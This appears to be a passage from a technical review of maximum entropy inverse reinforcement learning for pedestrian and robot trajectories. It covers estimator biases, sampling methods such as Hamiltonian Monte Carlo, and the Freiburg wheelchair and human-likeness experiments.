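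In the earlier walker example, the single feature, closeness, is 1 on the left and 3 on the right. Her recorded average is 1.6, and the correct weight is 0.42. Suppose the optimiser stops too early on the left, at a closeness of 1.5 instead of 1. The model can then match the recorded average only by predicting the left side 93% of the time, so the weight rises to 1.76, about four times the correct value. If the optimiser stops at 1.7, the predicted average exceeds 1.6 for every weight, and the weight grows without limit.

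The same error on the right has little effect. With a closeness of 3.5 instead of 3, the learned weight is 0.46. Extra optimisation time is therefore best spent on the classes that people choose most often.

Unfinished optimisation can also hide the missing excess. If the optimiser stops somewhat short of the minimum, the resulting trajectory has higher feature values than the mode, as a random sample would. The two errors partly cancel, so a better optimiser could make the learned weights worse. The engineer cannot rely on this cancellation, because the remaining excess depends on the optimiser's stopping rule rather than on the walker.

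A missing class is a different problem, because the error remains even if the program replaces each mode on its list with a large random sample from that mode's class.

### When demonstrations are nearly optimal

Multiplying all the weights by the same factor above one brings the demonstrations closer to optimal, and their average features approach those of the mode. In the first illustration, multiplying the true weights by ten reduced the error in the first normalised weight from 0.117 to 0.014. The mode approximation is therefore reasonable for estimating ratios between weights if the demonstrations are close to optimal and the optimiser finds the right modes.

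The scale does not improve in the same way. In the example of the long way round, suppose the true θ rises from 4 to 40, still with two free parameters. The deviations then add only 0.025 to the average feature. Mode matching attributes this to detours and learns θ = log(0.975/0.025), or about 3.66. This is less than a tenth of the true value, although the demonstrations are much closer to optimal. The predicted share of the long way drops to 2.5%, which may look acceptable, but a walker with the true weight would almost never take it.

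Multiplying all the weights by ten leaves the volume ratio between the classes at 16 to 1, because the curvature grows tenfold in both. If the best costs are exactly equal, the predicted split therefore stays wrong however precise the demonstrations are. The learned weights still become more accurate, because the missing log 16 is small compared with the larger costs. In the closeness example, true weights of 10 and 5 give a learned weight of about 5.69, an error of 14% instead of 139%.

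Wu, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving*, argue that the driving in ordinary traffic recordings need not be near-optimal. On recordings from roundabouts, their sampling method predicted human driving more accurately than the single-trajectory method of Kuderer and colleagues did.

### Weights for a robot that only follows the mode

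If a robot only ever follows the lowest-cost trajectory, choosing weights that make this trajectory resemble the recordings may be more useful than recovering the walker's true weights.

In the first illustration, the recorded features average 0.74 and 0.56. A robot with the true weights takes the lowest-cost crossing, at x = 0.2, where the features are 0.64 and 0.16. Their Euclidean distance from the recorded averages is 0.41. A robot with the mode-fitted weights crosses at x = 0.287, with features of about 0.51 and 0.33, which reduces the distance to 0.33, so by this measure it imitates the recorded behavior better despite having the wrong weights.

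Wainwright (2006), in *Inconsistent parameter estimation in Markov random fields*, proved a related result for models of many linked random variables, such as the pixels of an image. The model's parameters are learned from examples and then used to clean up a noisy observation. When there is too little computing time for exact methods in either step, learning the wrong parameters can be better, even with unlimited data. The errors from approximate learning can partly cancel those from approximate prediction, provided that both steps use the same approximation.

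Later experiments support the principle. *Learning Graphical Model Parameters with Approximate Marginal Inference* (2013) reports better results on difficult image problems from directly optimising the approximate method's predictions. *Prediction-Centric Learning of Independent Cascade Dynamics from Partial Observations* (2020) finds that, for processes that spread through a network, parameters learned with the same approximation used for prediction can predict better than perfectly reconstructed ones.

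None of this proves that a mode approximation is the right choice for a robot. Wainwright's approximations keep a substitute for the entropy, and the proofs require that substitute to be strictly convex. Using only the mode is equivalent to dropping this term, so the theorem does not cover it.

The advantage also depends on what the robot is meant to do. The walker's recordings have an average true cost of 1.30, compared with 0.80 for the robot with the true weights and 0.84 for the robot with the mode-fitted weights. The robot with the true weights matches her features less closely because its true cost is lower than hers. If the robot is meant to serve her preferences, the remaining difference of 0.41 is no reason to change the weights. If it is meant to move with typical human acceleration or clearance, the mode-fitted weights may be preferable.

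Mode-fitted weights can also lose their advantage when used for another purpose. If an engineer rescales them to the correct total of 2 and draws random crossings from the model, the average features are 0.63 and 0.79, compared with 0.74 and 0.56 in the recordings. This happens because learning had already shifted the mode to allow for part of the excess, and sampling adds the excess again.

### Noise that becomes intended behaviour

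In the same illustration, the walker's most likely crossing and her average crossing are both 20 centimetres to the left of the straight line. A robot with the mode-fitted weights would pass about 29 centimetres to the left every time, although the extra nine centimetres come entirely from random scatter on both sides of her preferred path.

A small sway can have a much larger effect on a feature such as squared acceleration. Suppose the walker takes ten seconds to sidestep one metre smoothly around the pillar and return to her line. This sideways movement adds about 0.19 to her integrated squared acceleration. Swaying two centimetres to each side once per second over the same ten seconds adds 3.1, or 16 times as much. If learning lowers the weight on acceleration to compensate, the robot will turn and brake more sharply than the walker did.

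Fitting the recordings with the same coarse spline as the planned trajectories removes much of this problem. If each of the five segments lasts two seconds, the spline cannot follow a sway with a period of one second, and most of the acceleration it adds disappears. Slower deviations remain, and a spline that is too coarse also removes real evasive movements.

We cannot always tell from the recordings alone where a deviation came from. Aswani and colleagues list measurement errors, departures from optimal behaviour and a mismatch between the model and the real decision process. Another reason, which Kuderer gives for the difference between optimised and recorded motorway trajectories, is that a single set of weights has to average over varied manoeuvres. A driver may have intended each manoeuvre exactly as performed, but the learning algorithm still treats the variation between them as noise.

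According to *Statistics with Set-Valued Functions* (2017), estimators that minimise the suboptimality of the data cannot tell measurement noise from suboptimal behaviour, because noise also makes the data look less optimal. The engineer needs to treat the two differently. A robot should ignore jitter from the tracking system, but if people keep away from a door because it often opens suddenly, the cost function needs another feature.

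One way to separate the causes is to model the noise. *Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (2021) assumes that people plan optimally but perceive and move imprecisely, and that some of the noise depends on the strength of the movement command. The method computes how such a person would act under given costs, then approximates the probability of the next recorded state at each time step. Deviations that the noise model accounts for then have less effect on the learned cost weights. This requires a realistic model of human movement noise, and errors in that model can also distort the weights.

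### Checking the learned weights

The excess cost of the recordings is the easiest quantity to check. For each recording x̃, the program optimises a trajectory x* in the same class and computes θ·f(x̃) − θ·f(x*). This difference grows with the scale of the weights, so the engineer should compare it with another quantity that does too, such as the cost difference between the best and second-best class.

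In the example of the long way round with two free parameters, the average excess is 1 and the detour's cost is 4, so their ratio is 0.25. Mode matching then overestimates the share of the long way by 25 percentage points. At a ratio of 0.5, there is no positive solution. The numbers would differ with other features and more classes, but a ratio near or above one half is a strong reason not to trust the learned choice probabilities.

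An engineer can also check the individual excesses after rescaling the weights so that the average excess equals d/2, which is 15 for a crossing with 30 free parameters. Under the quadratic model, most excesses should then lie between about 11 and 19. A few values around 100 suggest tracking failures or a feature that the model lacks.

The differences that remain between the learned and recorded features are less useful than they seem. In the first illustration, both learned features are 0.23 below their recorded values, although the scatter raised one feature four times as much as the other. Requiring the weights to sum to one makes the remaining differences equal, so their equality does not show that the noise was harmless.

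Simulation can reveal the bias more directly. The engineer chooses weights, samples trajectories from the full maximum entropy model with those weights, and runs the mode-based learning on them as if they were recordings. This requires sampling only once per test, not after every update. A useful choice is the weights learned from the real data, scaled so that the average excess is d/2.

For the first illustration, this means multiplying the estimated weights, 0.617 and 0.383, by 2.16. Learning from the simulated crossings then gives a first weight of 0.70 instead of 0.617, an upward bias of about 0.08. Subtracting this bias from the original estimate gives 0.53, much closer to the true 0.50. The correction is approximate because the bias depends on the weights. The test also assumes that real deviations follow the maximum entropy model, so it cannot detect a missing feature.

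The engineer can also repeat the learning with different normalisations. If every demonstration were optimal for the same weights, the ratios would not depend on this choice. For the first illustration, the normalised weight on f₁ comes out as follows:

| Rule during learning | True weights 1 and 1 | True weights 10 and 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the weight on f₁ | 0.71 | 0.54 |
| Make the weights sum to one | 0.62 | 0.51 |
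| Fix the weight on f₂ | 0.39 | 0.49 |

The correct value is 0.50 in both columns. The wide range in the first column shows that the normalisation strongly affects the result, while the narrow range in the second suggests that the ratio is fairly reliable. With two competing features and noise that raises both, the true value lies between the results of the two fixed-weight rules, but this is not guaranteed with more features. Li and colleagues also tried fixing the sum of the parameters or the first parameter in their simulations, and neither improved the results much. Different normalisations also use the same optimiser and list of classes, so their results can agree closely even when a class is missing.

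## Estimators that keep more of the distribution

The most likely trajectory leaves out the spread of trajectories around it, which causes much of the bias in the learned weights. Researchers have accounted for this spread by sampling trajectories around each mode, averaging over a list of candidates, and calculating the spread from the curvature of the cost. All of these methods aim to estimate E[f] more accurately and leave the rest of the learning procedure unchanged.

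### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

Kretzschmar and colleagues estimate the feature expectation with a Markov chain, a random sequence of trajectories in which each one is a modification of the one before. The simplest version proposes a random change to the spline and accepts it with probability min(1, p(x′)/p(x)), where x is the current trajectory and x′ the proposed one. The partition function cancels in this ratio, so the program doesn't need to compute it. In the long run, the chain visits each region in proportion to its probability under the model. But with 30 free parameters, nearly every random change makes the trajectory jerkier, and the chain rejects it unless the change is tiny.

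Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which Kretzschmar and colleagues call by its older name, Hybrid Monte Carlo, uses the gradient of the cost to make larger changes that still have a good chance of acceptance. The trajectory moves like a ball rolling without friction over a landscape whose height is the cost. For each demonstration, the procedure is:

1. Optimise a trajectory in the same class as the recording and start the chain there.
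2. Give the ball a random push by drawing a momentum u, with one standard normal number for each free parameter.
3. Take several small steps. In each, x moves in the direction of u, while u changes in the direction that lowers the cost.
4. Compute the energy θ·f(x) + ½|u|² before and after these steps. If it has risen by D, accept the new trajectory with probability exp(−D). If it hasn't risen, always accept.
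5. Reject the new trajectory if it belongs to a different class. After any rejection, count the old trajectory again.
6. Return to step 2, and at the end average the features of the whole chain.

A real frictionless ball would keep its energy constant, so step 4 would accept every proposal. The simulation's finite steps change the energy slightly, and the acceptance test corrects for this.

In the earlier illustration, a single number x describes the crossing, the features are (x − 1)² and 4x², and the true weights are both 1. The chain starts at the mode, x = 0.2, where the cost is 0.80. A push of u = 1 adds 0.50, for an energy of 1.30. Five steps of size 0.1 move the crossing to x = 0.52, where the ball has almost stopped and the energy is 1.313, so the program accepts the proposal with a probability of 99%. Over many pushes, the crossings scatter around 0.2 with a variance of 0.1, and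 their features average 0.74 and 0.56. These match the walker's recorded averages, so the gradient is zero at the true weights and the estimate is no longer biased.

### Why a chain stays in its class

A ball can only climb as high as its energy allows. In one dimension, crossing a barrier 10 units of cost above the mode requires a push u with ½u² ≥ 10, and only about one push in 130,000 is that strong. A path through the pillar has a cost far above 10. In theory the chain eventually reaches every class, but Kretzschmar and colleagues consider this unlikely in a reasonable time. Kuderer nevertheless checks the class of every sample, which is sensible because a finite step can jump over a thin obstacle.

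A single chain meant to represent the whole hall would therefore give the features of only the side where it started, but the two-stage model requires samples only from the recorded class.

The method still depends on finding modes. For learning the motion weights, the mode is only a starting point, so stopping the optimiser slightly early has little effect. But the choice weights depend on the optimised cost of each class, so a missing class or a poor optimum distorts them, and running longer chains doesn't fix this.

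Starting the chain at the mode also introduces an error. A typical crossing has a much higher cost than the mode, so the first trajectories in the chain have unusually low costs. If the chain is short, its average features lie between those of the mode and the correct expectation. Discarding the early part of the chain reduces this error.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. The excess cost varies from crossing to crossing with a standard deviation of about 4, so even 100 independent samples leave an error of about 0.4 in its average, and neighbouring samples in a chain are not independent. If each sample takes ten steps, 100 samples need 1,000 gradient evaluations, and thirty updates with twenty demonstrations need 600,000.

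Narrow peaks require more steps, because in a direction with curvature h, steps longer than 2/√h make the simulated motion unstable. If the curvature is 10,000 in one direction and 1 in another, the steps must be shorter than 0.02, and the ball needs about 80 of them to roll from the centre of the wide direction to its turning point. The features must also be differentiable, which rules out a feature that is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise, because it has no slope to follow.

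### Lists of candidate trajectories

A program can avoid both the chain and the optimiser by generating a list of feasible trajectories x₁, …, x_M and averaging over them:

E[f] ≈ Σ exp(−θ·f(xᵢ)) f(xᵢ) / Σ exp(−θ·f(xᵢ)).

This estimator uses the formula of the multi-mode approximation, with candidates in place of modes. Since the candidates also include mediocre trajectories, the average includes some of the spread that the modes leave out.

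Huang, Wu and Lv (2020), in *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to motorway driving. They argue that a single optimal trajectory is too strong an assumption, because people can drive suboptimally or have several good options. In their model, a driver imagines a few plans, estimates how each would turn out and picks one at random, with better plans more likely. Each candidate plan lasts five seconds and ends at one of eleven speeds, from 5 m/s below the current speed to 5 m/s above it, in the current lane or a neighbouring one. This gives up to 33 candidates, each described by one polynomial for motion along the road and another for motion across it.

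For each candidate, the program simulates how nearby cars would react and stores the resulting features. The candidates don't depend on the weights, so the program does this only once. Learning from 35 demonstrations by one driver took about 18 minutes on a desktop processor. Most of that time went into generating and simulating the candidates, because each of the 200 later updates only recomputed averages of the stored features. *HAD-Gen* (2025) still uses this estimator to learn driving rewards.

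A list this short leaves out many trajectories, such as lane changes that take more or less than five seconds and any trajectory that brakes and then accelerates again. The polynomials are also much smoother than the recordings. If the recorded jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) is higher than that of every candidate, no weighted average of the candidates can match it, and learning keeps lowering the cost weight on jerk. Huang and colleagues found this mismatch and replaced each recording with a polynomial that has the same start and end conditions. This makes matching possible but removes any real jerkiness in the person's driving.

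Another problem is that the list of candidates omits the recording. If some weights give the recording a lower cost than every candidate, scaling up those weights raises the likelihood without limit. Huang and colleagues penalize the squared weights to prevent overfitting, which also stops this growth.

### The list as a hidden prior

When all weights are zero, the formula gives every candidate the same probability. The number of candidates of each kind therefore acts as a prior, an assumption about the driver's behaviour before any learning.

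In Huang and colleagues' full list, 22 of the 33 candidates change lanes, so a model with zero weights gives a lane change a probability of two thirds. Suppose a driver changes lanes in only 4% of the five-second recordings, and all candidates of the same kind cost about the same. The driver's odds of staying in the lane are 24 to 1, while the list alone gives odds of 1 to 2. The learned costs have to make up this factor of 48, so a lane change must cost 3.87 more than staying. If the engineer had listed ten times as many speeds for the current lane, the list alone would give odds of 5 to 1. A cost difference of 1.57 would then be enough, and the same driver would appear to dislike lane changes less than half as much.

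Rosbach, James and colleagues (2019), in *Driving with Style*, use a much larger list. Their planner tries many accelerations and steering movements in parallel on a graphics processor and produces about 4,000 trajectories in each planning cycle, including lane changes, swerves and emergency stops. To limit their number, it repeatedly discards redundant partial trajectories that score badly under the current reward. They compare the result to Markov chain sampling, but their formula doesn't correct for the discarding.

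In an extreme case, the planner would generate trajectories with density proportional to exp(−θ₀·f(x)), where θ₀ are its current weights. The formula then multiplies this density by exp(−θ·f(x)), so the combined weights are θ₀ + θ. To match the recordings, θ must equal the true weights minus θ₀, so learning would return zero if the planner already had the right weights. The actual planner also tries to keep a variety of manoeuvres, so the distortion is probably much smaller, but nobody knows the density of its list, so the distortion can't be subtracted.

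The empirical features also depend on the planner, because Rosbach and colleagues replace each recorded drive with the closest trajectory on the list. This guarantees that the demonstration stays within the planner's limits. When the list was generated with expert-tuned weights, the replacements were on average 7% closer to the recorded drive than with random weights. Rosbach and colleagues expect that regenerating the list as the weights improve would speed up learning, but by the argument above it would also change the prior.

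Wu and colleagues divide the space of feature values into bins and resample the candidates so that each bin contains roughly the same number. This keeps clusters of nearly identical candidates from dominating the average. But equalizing the bins also imposes a prior, which differs from the uniform prior over spline parameters.

The difference can be large. Suppose the cost has one feature and the spline has 30 free parameters. Far more splines have a high feature value than a low one, so under a uniform prior over splines the average excess cost is 15. Under a prior that makes every feature value above the minimum equally common, the average is 1, and the same recordings give a weight one fifteenth as large. The first weight is not necessarily more realistic, since the number of spline parameters is partly arbitrary, but the scales of weights learned with different lists are not comparable.

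### Importance weights

If the program knows the probability density q(x) with which it generates each trajectory, it can divide by it:

E[f] ≈ Σ vᵢ f(xᵢ) / Σ vᵢ, with vᵢ = exp(−θ·f(xᵢ)) / q(xᵢ).

If the generator produces a kind of trajectory ten times too often, each trajectory of that kind then counts one tenth as much. The factors vᵢ are called importance weights and are separate from the weights of the cost function.

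In the example with one possible crossing on each side of the pillar, suppose the generator samples the left side nine times out of ten. Without the correction, matching her seven-to-three record would require 9 exp(2θ) = 7/3, or θ ≈ −0.67, which would wrongly imply that she likes being close to the pillar. Dividing each crossing's term by its sampling probability, 0.9 or 0.1, restores the correct weight, θ ≈ 0.42.

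The correction works well only if the generator resembles the model. Suppose both are Gaussians in 30 dimensions with the same centre. If the generator's spread is 20% too wide in every direction, 1,000 samples are worth about 230 samples from the model itself. If it is twice as wide, about 240,000 samples are worth only one. A generator that is too narrow is worse, because below about 0.71 times the correct spread, the variance of the importance weights is infinite and a single rare sample can dominate the average.

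Guided cost learning, which Chelsea Finn, Sergey Levine and Pieter Abbeel introduced in 2016, therefore adjusts the generator during learning to follow the current cost function. *Learning Reward Models for Cooperative Trajectory Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kurzer, Bitzer and Zöllner, 2022) combines guided cost learning with a planner that explores a tree of possible actions for several cars. At each step, the planner picks an action with a probability that grows exponentially with the action's estimated value. Multiplying these probabilities along a trajectory gives q.

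These probabilities cover only actions the tree search has already explored. If the search explores gentle braking more densely than hard braking, q doesn't account for this, so part of the hidden prior remains. Kurzer and colleagues tested the method on 50 demonstrations per scenario from their own planner, not on human driving. *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also builds on guided cost learning and uses a control policy (a rule that maps situations to actions) as the generator.

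### Optimised trajectories as samples

If a demonstration stays well clear of an obstacle, random samples made by slightly disturbing it do too, so the program gets no examples of collisions. Mehrdad, Meduri and Righetti (2025), in *Cost Function Estimation Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Observations*, instead generate trajectories by optimising the cost function at each stage of learning. Early weights produce trajectories that go straight through obstacles, and learning from these raises the weight on obstacle avoidance.

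The partition function then becomes a sum over the demonstration and the most recent optimised trajectories. In most of the experiments, Mehrdad and colleagues kept only the latest one, x₁. The log-likelihood of the demonstration is then

−log(1 + exp(−θ·(f(x₁) − f̃))),

and its gradient is p₁(f(x₁) − f̃), where p₁ is the probability that this two-trajectory model gives to x₁. Apart from the factor p₁, this is the single-trajectory update. The method differs from Kuderer's mainly in how it chooses its steps. It solves for the best change in the weights, with a penalty on large changes, and accepts it only if the next optimised trajectory comes closer to the demonstration in its features or its cost.

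In a simulation of a robot arm reaching around four boxes, the method needed 14 trajectories and 22 seconds, while the better of two methods based on local samples needed 55 trajectories and 51 seconds. Under the true cost function, the method's movements had a cost 14% above the optimum, compared with 18% for the other method. However, Mehrdad and colleagues computed the demonstrations with an optimiser and known weights, so they lacked the random deviations that bias mode-based learning. The method was not compared with Kuderer's. Mehrdad and colleagues also acknowledge that a trajectory missing from the method's small set can be more probable than the demonstration.

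*Learning Human Reaching Optimality Principles from Minimal Observation Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the method to recordings of human arm movements and lets the weights change during the movement. The model can then represent shifting priorities, but having several sets of weights can also make it easier to fit random deviations.

Another way to avoid sampling is to differentiate through the optimiser and adjust the weights directly until the optimised trajectory resembles the recording. Mehrdad and colleagues describe such methods as computationally demanding, because they solve a planning problem inside another optimisation. These methods also produce a single best trajectory rather than a distribution.

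### Correcting modes with curvature

The cheapest way to restore class volume is to calculate it from the second derivatives of the cost at each mode. With Hₖ as the matrix of these derivatives for class k, the corrected share is

wₖ ∝ exp(−θ·f(xₖ)) / √det Hₖ.

This gives the correct split of 94% to 6% in the earlier example, where two ways through the hall are equally good but one has four times the curvature in each of four dimensions. The program also raises each feature by its average excess within the class, estimated with the earlier formula ½ tr(H⁻¹Hⱼ). In the one-dimensional illustration, this adds 0.1 and 0.4 and reproduces the recorded averages exactly.

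The estimate fails where the cost is nearly flat. In a hall 10 metres wide, a curvature of 0.0001 across the hall gives the Gaussian a standard deviation of 100 metres and a volume about 25 times the hall's width. If the curvature is zero or negative in any direction, the formula gives no usable answer. Constraints such as a wall or a speed limit cause a similar error. When the best trajectory lies at the limit, the Gaussian includes trajectories on the forbidden side, which at least doubles the estimated volume in that direction.

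A related method expands the cost around the recording instead of the mode, so it doesn't need to optimise a trajectory at all. If g is the gradient of the cost at the recording and H its matrix of second derivatives there, the log-likelihood is approximately

−½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log det H − (d/2) log 2π.

The first term is minus the estimated excess cost of the recording. The second grows with the weights and keeps them from collapsing to zero. Multiplying all weights by c multiplies the excess by c and adds (d/2) log c to the second term. At the best scale, the average excess equals d/2, as it should. Muench and colleagues use such an expansion for two interacting agents and work backwards through the trajectory one time step at a time, which avoids inverting a very large matrix.

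Gonon and Billard (2023), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning of Pedestrian–robot Coordination*, learned cost functions in this way from 22 recorded scenes of people in a shopping mall. Training took four to seven minutes, depending on the features. They had to smooth their collision feature because the original dropped abruptly to zero when two people turned away from each other. They also had to start with a positive cost on acceleration because the learning would not converge otherwise.

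The expansion around a recording covers only nearby trajectories, so the choice between classes does not affect what is learned. In the roundabout experiments, the candidate list of Wu and colleagues gave more accurate predictions than this expansion or the single-trajectory method. They also point out that the expansion's second derivatives are slow to compute for long trajectories.

### Comparison

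| Estimator | Computation | Several classes | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single mode | One optimisation per demonstration and update | Uses only one | No spread; scale not determined |
| One mode per class | One optimisation per class, demonstration and update | Weights them by their best cost | No spread or class volume |
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | One optimisation and many gradient steps per expectation | Samples within the recorded class; the choice still relies on modes | Short chains; class volume missing from the choice |
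| Candidate list | Generates the list once, then only averages | Includes those on the list | Gaps and uneven density of the list |
| Importance-weighted samples | New samples as the weights change | Includes those the generator reaches | Few effective samples; errors in q |
| Modes with curvature correction | One optimisation and second derivatives per class, demonstration and update | Weights them by best cost and estimated volume | Flat directions, constraints and non-quadratic costs |

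## Evidence from pedestrians and mobile robots

A real pedestrian's true cost weights are unknown, so researchers can't check directly whether a method has recovered them. Instead, they measure how well a learned model predicts recorded walks, how human its trajectories look, and how a robot drives when it uses the model. For pedestrians, the main comparison between a mode approximation and random sampling comes from the Freiburg group that developed both methods.

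### Predicting recorded encounters

In 2012, Kuderer and colleagues reported that their Dirac version outperformed the social forces method, a standard crowd simulation in which a goal pulls each person forward while obstacles and other people push her away. They also used their method to steer a real robot. According to Kretzschmar and colleagues, the 2012 experiments suggested that gradient-based optimisation finds the best trajectory in each class, and the two-stage model also relies on this.

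Kretzschmar and colleagues later compared the two-stage model with the 2012 method on two sets of recordings. They recorded the first set themselves with a motion capture system in an area of about 11 by 8 metres. Four people read and memorised newspaper articles at numbered places, which kept their attention off walking. At a signal, they all walked to their next article at the same time, so they repeatedly had to avoid one another. One hour of recording produced 81 composite trajectories. In the dissertation, Kuderer describes what appears to be the same recording, but reports three people instead of four. The second set, which Pellegrini and colleagues published in 2009, covers 12 minutes at a hotel entrance and contains 71 composite trajectories of three to five people each.

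Kretzschmar and colleagues used five-fold cross-validation. They split each set into five parts and predicted each part with a model learned from the other four, which held about 65 encounters in the first set and 57 in the second. Besides the two maximum entropy methods, they tested social forces and reciprocal velocity obstacles, a method in which each person picks a velocity that avoids a collision as long as the others also adjust theirs. All four methods used the same features. The latter two have no feature weights, so Kretzschmar and colleagues adjusted their parameters until the simulated walks matched the recorded features as closely as possible. Previously published parameter values did no better. Every method also received each person's last recorded position as her goal.

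The two-stage model had the lowest errors on both sets, measured by features and by the distance between predicted and actual positions over the first four seconds. Kretzschmar and colleagues present these errors in graphs, without a table of values. They acknowledge that comparing features favours their own method but consider the distance in metres a fair measure.

Distance is also a biased measure, because it favours a model that always predicts the most common outcome. Suppose the walker passes the pillar 0.8 metres to the left seven times in ten, and 0.8 metres to the right otherwise. A prediction for the wrong side is then 1.6 metres off when she is level with the pillar.

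| Prediction | Wrong side | Average error beside the pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | 30% | 0.48 m |
| Random, with the correct 70–30 split | 42% | 0.67 m |
| Random, with a flattened 55–45 split | 48% | 0.77 m |

Mode matching produced the flattened split in the earlier example. The correct distribution does better than the flattened one but worse than a constant guess. Kretzschmar and colleagues do not explain how they reduced their model's distribution to a single distance. If they averaged over random samples, the two-stage model did better even though the averaging put it at a disadvantage. But if they used only its best trajectory, the result is weak evidence about whether the predicted spread is right.

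The motion capture set also has the same few people in every part, so it tests predictions for new encounters but not for new people. The hotel recordings are more varied, but the people there had less reason to get in each other's way.

### The human-likeness test

Kretzschmar and colleagues also ran what they call a Turing test. Ten people each watched 40 animated encounters, drawn equally from the recordings and from three models, and judged whether each encounter was human or machine-made.

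| Source of the animation | Judged human | Correct answers in an even mix with recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded people | 79% | – |
| Two-stage model with sampling | 68% | 56% |
| Dirac approximation | 40% | 70% |
| Social forces | 35% | 72% |

The last column, calculated from the second, shows how often the judges would be right if half of the animations were recordings and half came from the model. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

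With ten judges and about ten animations per source, each percentage is based on roughly 100 judgements. If these were independent, the standard error of a difference between two models would be about 7 percentage points. The 28-point gap between the two-stage model and the Dirac approximation is four times as large, and Kretzschmar and colleagues found it statistically significant. The 5-point gap between the Dirac approximation and social forces could easily be due to chance. The 2012 method may well predict positions better than social forces do, but this test provides hardly any evidence that its trajectories look more human.

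The 11-point difference between the two-stage model and real people could also be partly chance, but a much larger experiment suggests caution in concluding that people can't tell them apart. Webster and Amos (2019), in *A Turing Test for Crowds*, showed real and simulated crowds to 384 student volunteers and tested separately whether people can distinguish the two kinds of crowd and whether they can identify the real one. They found convincing evidence that people without special training can reliably distinguish them. The judges in Freiburg only had to label animations as human or machine-made, so their answers depended on what they expected human walking to look like on a screen, and they rejected 21% of the real recordings. Judges can therefore label a model "human" quite often even if it moves in a way that people would learn to recognise.

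### Which change made the difference

The two-stage model differs from the 2012 method in at least two ways, since it learns the motion weights by sampling and models the choice between classes separately. The gap between 68% and 40% may therefore not be due only to the better estimate of the feature expectation. Modeling the choice separately may be enough to make an animation look human, because the two people in it pass on the customary side.

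The animations may differ in a third respect, variation within a class. Random draws from the two-stage model differ in speed and path even within a class, while a draw from a Dirac distribution is always the optimised trajectory of some class. Kretzschmar and colleagues call both methods' predictions samples, but do not say whether the older method's samples also varied within a class. If those samples did not vary, the judges may have noticed only that the movements were too smooth.

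An ablation, an experiment that swaps one component at a time, could separate these explanations. Each of the three components has an old and a new version, which gives eight combinations:

- motion weights learned from modes or from samples
- class probabilities based on the best cost alone or on the separate choice model
- animations of optimised trajectories or of random samples.

All eight are necessary because the components can interact. For example, random samples might look worse than the modes when drawn with mode-fitted weights, which tend to be too small, although the samples look better than the modes when drawn with the correct weights.

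Such an experiment needs more judges. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of 10 percentage points requires about 390 independent judgements per combination. That would take roughly 80 people, each judging 40 animations plus the recordings for comparison.

Researchers can answer part of the question without judges. They can compare the choice models by the probability each assigns to the class people took in the test encounters. For the motion weights, they can fix the class to the recorded one and compare the spread of the predicted trajectories with that of the real ones.

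If the choice model accounts for most of the improvement, an engineer could add it to a mode-based method and avoid the hundreds of thousands of gradient evaluations that sampling requires. Sampling is worth the computation if most of the improvement comes from the motion weights.

### A wheelchair in a corridor

The robot in the Freiburg experiments was an electric wheelchair with two laser scanners and a desktop computer mounted on the back. It located itself on a map, picked out moving objects of roughly human size and planned a composite trajectory for itself and the people nearby.

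The program made a new plan five times a second. Since optimisation takes time, it predicted where the wheelchair would be 0.2 seconds later and started the new trajectory there. At half a metre per second, that is 10 centimetres ahead. The learned model typically covered only the next 10 seconds. Beyond that, each agent followed a path from an A* search with a simpler cost based on time and distance to obstacles.

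Sampling is too slow while driving, so the wheelchair always followed the best trajectory of the most likely class. The judges in the human-likeness test had instead watched animations of random samples, whose variation may have made them convincing. The wheelchair's motion lacked that variation, so the test result does not apply to it. Sampling affected the driving only through the learned weights.

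In one run, the wheelchair encountered an unmapped obstacle in the corridor as a pedestrian approached from the other direction. The program predicted that the two would pass the obstacle on different sides, and they did. In another run, the pedestrian kept to the side that the wheelchair had chosen, so the program revised its prediction and the wheelchair took the other side. In this case, having an optimised trajectory ready for each class was at least as useful as having the right probabilities.

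The same list of trajectories also lets a person share control. Kretzschmar and colleagues had the wheelchair's user indicate a direction with the joystick. The program added the squared angle between this direction and each trajectory's direction to that trajectory's cost. This term affected only which of the already optimised trajectories the program chose, not their shape. For example, the user could push the joystick to choose the left side of an obstacle and leave the steering to the program.

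These runs show that the system works, but they are a weak test of the learned weights. A separate safety program could slow the wheelchair down whenever a collision was close, so the lack of accidents does not show that the model's predictions were good. The experiments also assumed that each pedestrian's destination was known.

### Teaching two driving styles by remote control

Kuderer tested whether the method can also learn how a particular person wants the robot to drive. He demonstrated two styles by steering the wheelchair, one slow and close to the obstacles and the other faster and further away. The program learned a set of weights for each style and then drove the wheelchair ten times with each set in the same place. The wheelchair passed the obstacle at about 1 metre with the first set and about 2 metres with the second, as in the demonstrations. Its average speeds also closely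 matched the demonstrated ones.

Kuderer then moved the wheelchair to a different environment with a narrow passage near the start. With both sets of weights, the wheelchair drove through the middle of the passage, and the styles differed again at a later obstacle. A fixed minimum distance of 2 metres would have kept the wheelchair out of the passage, whereas a weighted cost allows a small clearance where every alternative is worse.

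This is good evidence that a few learned weights can transfer a style from one place to another. It doesn't show that sampling works better than using modes, because Kuderer did not repeat the experiment with the Dirac approximation. A mode approximation should do well under these conditions, since a single driver who deliberately repeats one manoeuvre is probably close to optimal under some set of weights, and the wheelchair followed a mode anyway.

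### The comparison with an A* planner

Kretzschmar and colleagues also compared their model with a planner that uses A* in space and time and assumes that every pedestrian keeps walking at a constant velocity. They recorded two people who made way for a third in a hallway, replayed the movements of those two in a simulation, and let each planner control the third person. The results are averages over ten scenarios:

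| Planner | Smallest distance to a pedestrian | Average speed | Time steps blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned model | 0.34 m | 0.56 m/s | 0% |
| A*, planned distance 0.2 m | 0.16 m | 0.49 m/s | 1% |
| A*, planned distance 0.8 m | 0.38 m | 0.27 m/s | 60% |

The A* planner came uncomfortably close to people when the planned distance was small. With the large distance, it stayed about as far from people as the learned model did, but in 60% of the time steps it could not find a path and had to stop. A planner that assumes constant velocities predicts that two people walking side by side will stay together and block a hallway. Roboticists call this kind of failure the freezing robot problem.

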